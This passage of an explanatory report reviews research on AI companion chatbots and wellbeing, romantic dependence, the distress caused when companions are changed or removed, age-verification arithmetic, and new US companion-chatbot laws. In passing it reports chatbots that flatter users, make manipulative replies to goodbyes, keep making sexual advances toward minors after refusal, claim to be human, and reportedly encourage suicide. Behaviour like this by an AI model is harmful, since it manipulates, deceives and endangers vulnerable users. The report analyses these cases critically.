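People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. The personal conversations could have done harm, or the political ones could have done some good. To check, Kirk and colleagues compared the personal group with people in another study who had used the chatbot only once, a month earlier, and found that the two groups were doing about equally well. Because participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, this only weakly suggests that the personal conversations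 were useless rather than harmful.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a possible social harm from sycophantic chatbots. They ran five experiments with 3,075 people and followed some of them for three weeks. Over that time, users of a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real-world interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

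If a chatbot always agrees, a friend who sometimes disagrees may start to seem tiring. But people can become less satisfied with their friends without seeing them less or feeling lonelier, and three weeks is too short to show whether anyone lost a friendship. The finding also makes the benefit of feeling heard less clear, because the quality that relieves loneliness for an evening may also make other people less appealing.

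### A year with Character.AI

Trials rarely last longer than a few weeks, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed existing Character.AI users for about a year in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 American adults from September 2024 onward and reached 439 of them again. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how much they confided in them.

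Heavier use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But the researchers found an indirect link. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to still use them more a year later, when heavier use went with lower wellbeing. This link was between 0.02 and 0.03 SD and was barely statistically significant for all three measures.

Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The paper's subtitle states that companionship predicts lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction", but the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with that year's chatbot use and wellbeing. To show that chatbots displace people, they would need to know how much in-person contact users had at the start. For example, a man whose closest friend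 had moved away could have less company, spend more time on Character.AI and have lower wellbeing, all because of the move.

The people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were also less likely to return for the second survey, as were those with the highest wellbeing. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. If the first figure covers everybody who started, some of that fall came from happier people dropping out. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but a correction can't fully replace the missing answers. They also didn't follow a comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots, whose wellbeing might have fallen over the same year too.

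### Why the results conflict

Some of these results are compatible. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an hour without changing it over a month, and a heavy user can be lonelier than other people without the chatbot having caused it. The remaining disagreement has several sources.

How much a chatbot seems to help depends partly on whether researchers compare it with fifteen minutes of doing nothing or with talking to a person, which makes it look less helpful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. Participants had briefly met their human partners face to face, which may have helped, and it's unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion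 Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games for three weeks. This is fairer than giving people nothing, because both groups have a daily activity.

Products also differ. The same review reports that a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' wellbeing over six weeks, compared with students who weren't assigned the app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of Flourish, matches this design. Flourish is the app that made no manipulative replies to goodbyes in the earlier test. Its chatbot leads users into short exercises based on wellbeing research, so the exercises may have helped more than the companionship did. Students who know they have been given a wellbeing app may also expect to feel better. The result is encouraging for Flourish, but it isn't evidence that an app built around a possessive girlfriend would have the same effect.

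Participants in most trials use chatbots very little. In the ChatGPT trial, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Adam Raine exchanged more than 650 messages with ChatGPT on some days, according to his parents. Nobody has run a trial with use that heavy, so when trials find little harm, it may be because participants used the chatbots so little.

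Novelty can distort short studies too. In the British trial, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. A one-day study would have greatly overstated the appeal of warmth.

Nearly all of these results rely on self-reports. Someone who counts the chatbot as company may truthfully report feeling less lonely while seeing fewer people. Researchers therefore need to measure contact with other people separately, preferably with a method that relies less on memory, such as a daily diary.

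Dropout can make a chatbot look better than it is if people who feel worse stop answering, or worse than it is if people who feel better lose interest. In both the ChatGPT trial and the Character.AI study, fewer than four in ten participants stayed to the end.

Finally, the effect itself may differ from person to person. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that it varies with age, patterns of use and attachment style (how people tend to relate to those close to them). Heavy, dependent use seems to be linked to more loneliness particularly among people who already lack human support. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that some people benefit while others get worse.

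### The people missing from the experiments

The experiments that reported participants' ages or eligibility rules enrolled only adults. Researchers usually recruit from online panels of paid adult volunteers, and a study of minors normally needs a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. As in surveys, asking parents can exclude teenagers who secretly confide in a chatbot. It is also harder to ethically justify assigning 14-year-olds than adults to use a product suspected of harming them.

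People in crisis are missing from these studies for related reasons. A researcher who learns that a participant is suicidal has to get them help, and that help changes the outcome the study was meant to measure. The ChatGPT trial didn't exclude people in crisis in its published entry rules, and it gave participants details of mental health support. But it dropped anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which someone in a breakdown could easily do.

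Large trials of ordinary adults can't fill this gap. Suppose a warm chatbot made 1% of its users worse by one standard deviation (SD), a serious decline, and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by only 0.01 SD, far too little for the British trial to distinguish from zero. About 20 of that trial's 2,028 participants could have been badly affected without changing the overall result. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may be at risk of more direct harm.

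Researchers could study teenagers more safely by reducing their chatbot use than by introducing it. If the teenagers and their parents agreed, researchers could offer a random selection of existing users a daily time limit and track everyone's loneliness, sleep and time with friends for several months. They would have to watch for distress among teenagers who lost time with a chatbot they relied on. Because only teenagers willing to involve a parent would take part, the results might not apply to those who keep their chats secret.

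## Measuring dependence and harm in romantic use

The wellbeing trials mostly enrolled ordinary adults for a few weeks of light use, so they provide little evidence about people who regard a chatbot as a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. Researchers studying those people first have to define harm, because a user can love a chatbot, talk to it for hours and miss it badly without being worse off.

### What would count as harm

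Reports on romantic use often conflate four things. Strong attachment means that the user cares about the companion and would miss it. Heavy use means that the user spends a lot of time with it. Emotional dependence goes further, in that the user is distressed without the companion or neglects the rest of their life because of it. Loss of human relationships means that the user sees less of other people, or feels less close to them, than they would without the companion.

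Three invented users show how dependence and harm can occur separately. Frank, a 78-year-old widower with few friends, talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening and calls it his sweetheart. Nina, 15, practices on a boyfriend character for ten minutes a day because she wants to ask out a boy in her class. Paul, 41, spends half an hour most nights with a girlfriend persona and hides it from his wife.

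| | Frank | Nina | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attachment | Yes | Slight | Some |
| Heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Emotional dependence | Unclear until the app goes down for a week | No | No |
| Loss of human relationships | Little, since he had few | None so far | Possibly his marriage |
| Where harm might lie | Refusing company he would once have accepted | Coming to expect a partner who never disagrees | Deceiving his wife |

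Frank looks worst on the first two measures, yet he may benefit the most from his companion. The fair comparison is with how he would do if he spent his evenings alone, or if he used a chatbot that encouraged him to see people. If he started turning down his daughter's weekly invitation to Sunday lunch to stay with the companion, there would be a stronger case that it was harming him.

Nina would pass any questionnaire about dependence, because the possible harm to her is a false idea of romance that might not show for years. Paul would pass too, but the person most likely to suffer is his wife, and a survey of chatbot users would never reach her. It's also hard to say how much of the problem the chatbot causes, since a secret friendship with a colleague could hurt her in the same way.

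### What the dependence scales ask

The main scale for emotional dependence on chatbots began as a scale for dependence on people. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale on 762 people, of whom 212 were emotionally dependent. The scale has two parts, which measure submission to the other person and craving for them. Under the paper's definition, some dependence between people is normal, and it is pathological only if it causes excessive suffering to the person or to those close to them, who in Paul's case would include his wife.

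Researchers adapted the scale by putting a chatbot in the partner's place. Fang and colleagues used the adapted version in their four-week ChatGPT trial. One item reads "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", and another concerns whether the user could bear to lose access. The trial's second scale, for problematic use, comes from addiction research. According to Phang and colleagues, it covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use of the chatbot to change one's mood.

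Ali (2025) considers basing such questionnaires on addiction symptoms a conceptual limitation, and presents a 12-item alternative, LLM-D12. But some of its items for "relationship dependency" describe benefits. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" and another item about the chatbot making social life more interesting. A user whose companion relieves his loneliness therefore gets a higher dependency score for a benefit.

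Another scale, in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), has the same problem. Its items on emotional dependence include "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" and one about feeling sad and anxious at the thought of losing the connection. Many happily married people would agree with both items if they were about a spouse instead of an AI, which suggests that the items measure affection as well as dependence.

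Psychologists haven't agreed on when love between humans becomes a problem either. The review *Problematic Love Behaviors and Correlated Factors* found that 54% of studies used "manic love", 33% emotional dependence and 13% addiction. Most of the work on mania came from the United States, most on dependence from Spanish-speaking countries and most on love addiction from Italy.

A dependence scale that includes some ordinary affection could still be useful if high scorers went on to lose sleep, fail exams or drop their friends, but there is little evidence so far on whether they do. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers from 1,589 Chinese students, with an average age of 14.6, to five adapted items on craving. Students who reported more anxiety scored slightly higher (a correlation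 of 0.166), but anxiety accounted for less than 3% of the differences in scores. Yang and colleagues also showed that the scale measures something other than addiction to short videos, but they didn't test it against problems in daily life. They state that it doesn't measure addiction to AI, so a headline about "AI-addicted teenagers" would misreport the study.

The scales may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four called themselves dependent, yet as a group they scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match people's experience.

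That conclusion is only partly right. Only five of the 74 people used chatbots for companionship. Most of the others described relying on them for schoolwork, decisions and quick answers, so their low scores on a scale of *emotional* dependence may have been accurate. This explanation works less well for the low scores on items such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots".

The scale used in the ChatGPT trial may also have measured some practical reliance as emotional dependence. The link between heavier use and emotional dependence was stronger among people assigned impersonal topics, who mostly asked for advice and explanations, than among those who could discuss anything.

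Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by measuring love separately. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) presents a scale for romantic love toward AI, developed with three independent samples. Researchers could give people that scale along with questions about failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use, neglected duties and time with friends. Asking again a year later would let them see whether love predicts trouble or only loss of control does.

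### What adults report

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people use chatbots romantically. Robb and Mann asked only teenagers about romance and flirting, while the Pew and Elon surveys of adults covered emotional support and friendship.

The most detailed evidence on adults comes from a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. More posts described a relationship that began by accident (10.2% of all posts) than one that began by design (6.5%). Over a third of posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, though Replika users have their own forum.

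The results look favorable. The model classified 25.4% of posts as describing a clear net benefit and 3.0% as describing a clear net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2% of posts, emotional dependence in 9.5%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

These are percentages of posts, although the paper sometimes presents them as percentages of users, and one enthusiastic member could have written several posts. The model labelled about seven in ten posts as having no overall verdict, so the 71% that mentioned no harm include many that were never about harm, such as pictures of the couple. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the classification with a second model, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately.

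The paper's overview mislabels 72.1% as the share of users who are single, and concludes from it that companions mainly serve people without human relationships. The detailed results show that this figure also includes every post that didn't mention a partner, so it would probably include someone like Paul.

The most serious limitation is the choice of forum, because members vote for the posts they like, the rules protect a supportive atmosphere, and people who gave up on their companions have little reason to stay. The eight-to-one ratio of benefits to harms therefore can't be applied to romantic users in general. The posts are still good evidence that some people value these relationships and can explain why. One member with borderline personality disorder, which can make ordinary conversation feel threatening, wrote that talking to the companion was restful and left more energy for human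 friends.

Other posts are worrying. One member applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to a companion. Another felt panic at the thought of losing theirs and didn't care whether people called it dependence.

About 2% of posts described harm to human relationships and 3% described improvement. The cause of the harm isn't always clear. In some cases, relatives reacted with horror when they found out about the user's relationship with the chatbot, and the user felt rejected. Either the chatbot or the relatives' reaction could have caused the rift, so an interviewer would need to ask how close the family was before anyone knew.

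Guilt is a more specific sign of trouble. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied posts by Replika users and found that dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs the user must meet. Fang and colleagues also cite this finding. It is the closest match to the "submission" half of the original dependence scale. A user who stays up late so the character won't be sad has taken on a duty to something that, as far as anyone knows, can't be disappointed. The companies could remove the manipulative goodbyes and much of this pressure without ending the romance.

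### What teenagers report

The forum bans minors, so we can't use it to learn about Nina. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely written by someone aged 13 to 17, based on clues such as mentions of exams and parents. Nobody verified the ages. The researchers paraphrased the quotations in their results to protect the writers, so a reporter shouldn't print them as a teenager's own words.

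Some users' accounts support the idea that romantic chatbot use can be harmless practice. One user wrote that rehearsing romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another described working out, in a setting that felt safe, what they did and didn't want from a relationship.

In other cases, practicing with a chatbot interfered with real relationships. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Another found that real people had trouble meeting the expectations the user had formed with the chatbot.

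Several users also described characters that kept making sexual advances after a clear refusal. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that teenagers could learn from this that consent is negotiable. They have no evidence yet that these interactions change how teenagers treat one another, but a product shouldn't persist in sexual advances toward a minor either way.

The study can't show how common these experiences are. Its search favored posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and its instructions for extracting quotations prioritized dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who flirted with a character for a month, got bored and left would seldom appear. The study therefore probably makes romantic use look worse than it is, the opposite of the likely bias in the forum for adults.

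### When a companion changes or disappears

Users' reactions when a company changes or removes a companion can show how much they depend on it. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, under regulatory pressure. The characters remained, but many users felt that theirs had become someone else. A study by De Freitas and colleagues found mourning and worse mental health, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). When the companion app Soulmate shut down, most of the 58 users in another study experienced it as a loss, often describing a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere.

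The largest protest followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users, but has since retired it. On the Reddit forum, one member compared the week without GPT-4o to having their heart torn out. About one in six of the forum's top posts concerned model changes and loss, but the researchers stopped collecting posts that August, so the share may be unusually high.

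To look for a pattern across such events, Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For 19 of the disruptions, they had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before the change with the two weeks after it, using about seven million posts and comments. They used programs to score the text for signs of distress, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to help account for unrelated changes in distress.

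| Sign of distress | Immediate change in the odds, average event | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | 0% to +21% |
| Stress | +6% | 0% to +12% |
| Suicidal expression | +12% | −1% to +25% |

(The intervals are converted from the paper's figures.)

A 12% rise in the odds would, for example, take suicidal expression from 20 in every 1,000 posts to about 22. The interval includes zero, so the average rise could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for changes that took away something the relationship relied on, such as the character itself or romantic conversation. After those changes, the odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more than after other changes (interval 10% to 91%).

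The averages don't describe ordinary updates, because an event was listed only if users complained about it or lost access altogether. The programs that scored the posts were trained on forums such as one for suicidal people. Members mourning a deleted character may write that it "died" or that the company "killed" it, and a program could misclassify some of this as suicidal language. The posts also can't show whether any individual got worse, because different people may have been writing after the change.

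Even if every figure is right, the distress shows only that people were attached, not whether the attachment was good or bad for them. A man can cry for weeks over his dog without having been harmed by owning it, and people also suffer when they give up something that was ruining their lives.

Former users' condition some months later would be more informative. If they were sleeping better and seeing friends they had neglected, the companion had probably been interfering with their sleep and friendships. If they were still lonelier than before, it had probably been helping, or losing it suddenly had harmed them. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days. Stress faded slightly over that time, which is consistent with ordinary adjustment, upset users leaving the forum, or both.

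The study identifies a harm that doesn't depend on whether the romance was healthy. The company can end or alter the relationship at any time, and 22 of the 30 disruptions came without any practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep the old model for a while. Loneliness rose more after those disruptions than after the others. Fifteen of the 30 were at least partly for safety or legal reasons, so a measure that protects some users can hurt others if the company imposes it suddenly.

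### Is romantic use harmful in itself?

People who defend these relationships point out that adults may choose whom, or what, to love. Many users know exactly what a language model is. One forum member wrote, "I'm not lonely", and listed a family, hobbies and a fulfilling job. Others, who had been hurt by partners or found human company exhausting, regard a kind chatbot as an improvement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that regulators should target manipulative behavior and avoid blanket restrictions that would also remove the benefits.

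Critics reply that the choice is less free than it looks, because the company controls the chatbot the user loves. One user in the study of teenagers' posts kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. A company that charges for affection earns most from people who can't get it elsewhere, and has little reason to help them find it. This is a strong argument about business practices, but it doesn't show that the romance itself is harmful. A user could have the same relationship with a model on their own computer, with no subscription and nobody who could take it away.

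The other criticism is that chatbots distort what people expect of intimacy. A partner who is always available, never tires and rarely disagrees could make human partners seem disappointing. Novels and films have long portrayed unrealistic lovers, but a chatbot also replies and adapts to each user. Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues on flattering chatbots make this criticism plausible, though they weren't about romance.

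Researchers could settle more of this than they have so far:

| What to observe | Would favor the defenders | Would favor the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Time with friends and family in the first year, compared with similar people who have no companion | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Attempts to cut down | Users who want to stop can do so | Many try repeatedly and fail |
| Spending | Unrelated to loneliness | Highest among the loneliest, and rises after the character pleads |
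| Life six months after a companion disappears | Lonelier, with nothing gained | More sleep, more friends, relief that it ended |
| Later relationships of teenagers who rehearsed with a chatbot, compared with equally shy teenagers who didn't | More confident, and clearer about boundaries | Less able to accept disagreement or refusal |

For adults, the evidence so far supports concern about romantic users who can't stop, who are giving up friends or sleep, or who feel responsible for a program's feelings. It doesn't support the claim that romantic use is harmful in itself. A clinician would learn more by asking Frank whether he turns down his daughter's invitations than whether he loves his companion.

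The case for caution is stronger for teenagers. Frank and Paul have both been married, so they can compare a chatbot with a person in a way Nina can't yet. This argument rests on her inexperience, and nobody has followed teenagers like her long enough to find out whether the practice helps or hurts. In the meantime, a parent can watch whether she ever speaks to the boy.

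## Checking whether new safeguards and laws work

Companies and legislators have acted before long-term studies of teenagers are complete. Since October 2025, Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to minors, OpenAI has begun predicting its users' ages, and Meta has begun alerting parents. California and New York have passed laws on what a chatbot may write to a child. Outsiders have tested few of these measures, and a company's announcement of a feature doesn't show whether it works.

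The same five questions apply to all of them:

1. Whom does it cover? A rule for minors wouldn't have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.
2. How does the company find out a user's age?
3. What does it stop? A time limit won't improve the replies a teenager gets within it.
4. What does it cost other users? Adults may have to upload an identity document, and some teenagers may lose a chatbot that was helping them.
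5. What data would show that it works?

### Character.AI's ban on chats with minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then cut off the chats in late November, though they could still use its characters to make things like videos and stories. The ban prevents sexual role-play, bad replies in a crisis and dependence for any teenager it reaches, without the company having to make its characters behave better, but it also ends harmless chats.

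The ban's effectiveness depends on the age check, which combines Character.AI's own estimates of users' ages with an outside verification service. MIRROR-Eval tested what the company's characters wrote after the ban, but not whether a 14-year-old could still reach them. An outsider could test this with few resources by registering accounts as adults, writing about homework and parents, and counting how many accounts the company asks for proof of age.

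Character.AI could publish how many minors it removed and how many adults it removed by mistake, but only a survey of teenagers could show where the minors went. That matters because a 15-year-old who moved to an app with weaker safeguards may be in more danger than before.

### OpenAI's age prediction and parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026. The controls cover only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Age prediction is meant to identify the rest, including those who gave a false date of birth.

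When the system classifies a user as someone who may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence, and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. OpenAI said in January that it defaults to the safer version when it has incomplete information about someone's age. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that none of its adult-registered test accounts switched to the teen version. That's hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, since the company knows little about a new account. Perhaps a stated adult age counts heavily in the classification.

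Parents can do little about such a mistake. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a parent can't verify a teenager's age for them. The company suggests talking to the teenager about verifying it themselves, but a 15-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to agree.

The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in teen mode and resented having to give up privacy to get out. They can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. OpenAI says that it never receives these and that Persona deletes them within seven days. OpenAI's help page says that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

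### The arithmetic of age checks

Suppose a chatbot has a million accounts, of which 10% belong to minors. The age check mistakes 10% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The check misses 10,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults. The second number is larger because there are nine times as many adults as minors, even though the error rate for adults is half the rate for minors. A third of the people in teen mode are adults. If two-thirds of those adults appeal, 30,000 people have to submit a selfie or an identity document, and 15,000 stay restricted.

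A company can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Among 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, a stricter age check might miss only 2% of the minors (2,000) but restrict 15% of the adults (135,000). The number of minors caught therefore doesn't show how well the check works unless the company also reports how many adults it restricted.

Few published error rates exist for age checks on chatbots. Press reports about OpenAI's planned adult mode gave a 12% error rate. If that is the share of minors who pass as adults, the check in the example would miss 12,000 minors. The figure doesn't show how many adults OpenAI restricts by mistake, and the system may have changed since those reports.

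Face scans also misjudge age. When the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated age-estimation software in 2024, the most accurate program was off by about three years on average on a large set of visa photos. That is accurate enough to distinguish most 10-year-olds from adults, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. A company can require identification from anyone who looks under 21, for example, but this will include many young adults.

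The harm done by an age-check error also depends on what the service restricts. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can still get help with a spreadsheet, but an adult whom Character.AI mistakes for a minor loses the chats altogether. Stricter restrictions therefore need more accurate age checks.

### Meta's alerts and topic lists

Since July 2026, Meta has alerted parents when a teenager clearly refers to suicide or self-harm in a chat with Meta AI. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive them, so a check on whether the alerts work would start by asking Meta what share of teenage users have parents who use those tools.

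A program flags chats, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Human review should remove many false alarms, but some will still reach parents because Meta says it will notify them even when the teenager's intent is unclear. The alert doesn't quote the message and includes experts' advice on how to raise the subject. Meta is also building a way to alert emergency services about users of any age who are at imminent risk. This would be one of the few safeguards that reach vulnerable adults.

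In October 2026 Meta extended another tool to its Meta AI app. Parents who turn on supervision can see the topics a teenager has raised over the past seven days but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but a harmful conversation can appear under a harmless topic. Mathias Habib's parents say that ChatGPT used philosophy to persuade him to die, but a parent who saw only "philosophy" on a list might have thought it was a healthy interest.

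An independent test of Meta AI could copy the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of ChatGPT, in which newly linked accounts produced no alerts. Testers would link accounts to a simulated parent, send Meta AI explicit statements and hints, and record which messages led to an alert and how quickly. Meta would have to supply the number of false alarms. It should also ask teenagers whether they stopped confiding in the chatbot once they knew about the alerts and, if so, whether they confided in a person instead.

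### What California and New York require

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Raine's parents supported the bill, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on October 28.

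| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exemptions | The same, with further exemptions for colleges and workplaces | Nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except single-purpose and internal business tools |
| Main duties | A suicide and self-harm protocol and AI disclosure; for known minors, break reminders and measures against sexual content | Finding out ages; assessing risks before release; limits on memory, notifications and time; measures against harmful replies; audits | Not giving minors any of 12 "unsafe" features, such as claims to have emotions, flattery or sexually explicit replies |
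| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations; children who suffer actual harm can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, among other remedies |
| Start | January 2026; yearly reports from July 2027 | January 2027; most duties from July 2027; first audits due by January 2029 | January 1, 2027 |

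It is safer to rely on the statutes than on summaries, which can differ from them. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1119* (2026) opens with a summary that describes a yearly risk assessment, but the text of the law, further down the page, requires one before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, including the break reminder every three hours. According to *Adam's Law*, a guide to the law by two lawyers (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1. For those six months, California seems to have neither the old protections for minors nor most of the new ones, though the suicide protocol for all users stays in force.

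If a child is in imminent danger of self-harm, the law requires the company to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Senator Padilla's office overstates this when it says that the law requires notice to a parent. Adam Raine received dozens of referrals to help, so a company could follow the law named after him and still leave parents like his uninformed. The company must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then also keep the relevant chats for at least three years, which should help future investigators.

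Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, which did far worse than ChatGPT in MIRROR-Eval. The full audit reports are confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

SB 1119 sets more concrete default limits. Unless a parent changes them, a child gets at most an hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no lasting memory of earlier chats. The law makes an exception for information a chatbot needs to keep the child safe, so something like OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier chats could continue.

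New York's law has no such exception. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session, presumably to stop companies from exploiting what teenagers confide. Read literally, though, the rule would also stop a chatbot from connecting a teenager's question on Tuesday with suicidal thoughts they mentioned on Monday. The attorney general can write regulations under the law and should resolve this problem early.

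The two states also set different standards. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent bad replies, including flattery disproportionate to the context, while New York prohibits flattery outright. Because replies are partly random, no company can promise that its chatbot will never flatter a child, and it is unclear from the text whether a hundred flattering messages are one violation or a hundred. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

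### How the states find out who is a child

Both states depart from the usual rule that a company's duties begin only when it knows a user is a minor. In California, a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In New York, it may offer features prohibited for minors only to users it has verified are adults. A company can therefore avoid age checks by giving everyone a chatbot that is safe enough for children.

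For apps, California relies mainly on an age signal from the phone or computer. The operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then passes an age bracket to each app. Chatbot companies therefore don't each have to collect identity documents, but the signal will be wrong if someone enters a false age, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet will be classed as an adult.

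Chatbots that people open in a web browser may receive no signal. They will have to meet a stricter standard, which the state's attorney general is still finalizing. The proposed rules allow face scans and identity documents but not a user's own statement. A teenager might therefore face a tougher check in a browser than in the app for the same chatbot.

New York also bars companies from relying on a user's own statement that they are an adult. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, companies must offer at least two methods of checking age, one of which either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

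### The twelve state laws

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared them in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, just before California and New York added their newest ones. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

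All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also gave minors extra protection. The exceptions were Rhode Island and, before its new law, New York. They otherwise differ a good deal. Connecticut comes closest to a ban, because it forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

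Two less publicized provisions address failures in the reported cases. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to *any* user, as a chatbot reportedly did to Wongbandue. Oregon requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, when someone remains suicidal after the chatbot has given them crisis resources. According to her mother's lawsuit, ChatGPT failed Alice Carrier at that point.

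Most of the other new duties protect only minors. An adult who is becoming delusional gets the AI disclosure and, if he mentions suicide, a referral. Neither would have helped Stein-Erik Soelberg much, who knew that he was talking to ChatGPT.

### Congress, the FTC and other countries

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to his office's press release, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The committee's version, *S. 3062* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to the full Senate on May 11 and is on the Senate's calendar, but it isn't yet law. If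 it becomes law, it will take effect 180 days later, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

In June, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a milder package, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that supporters see it as a minimum that states can exceed, while 44 attorneys general warned that it could weaken their power to enforce stronger rules. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, which conflict with the House package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

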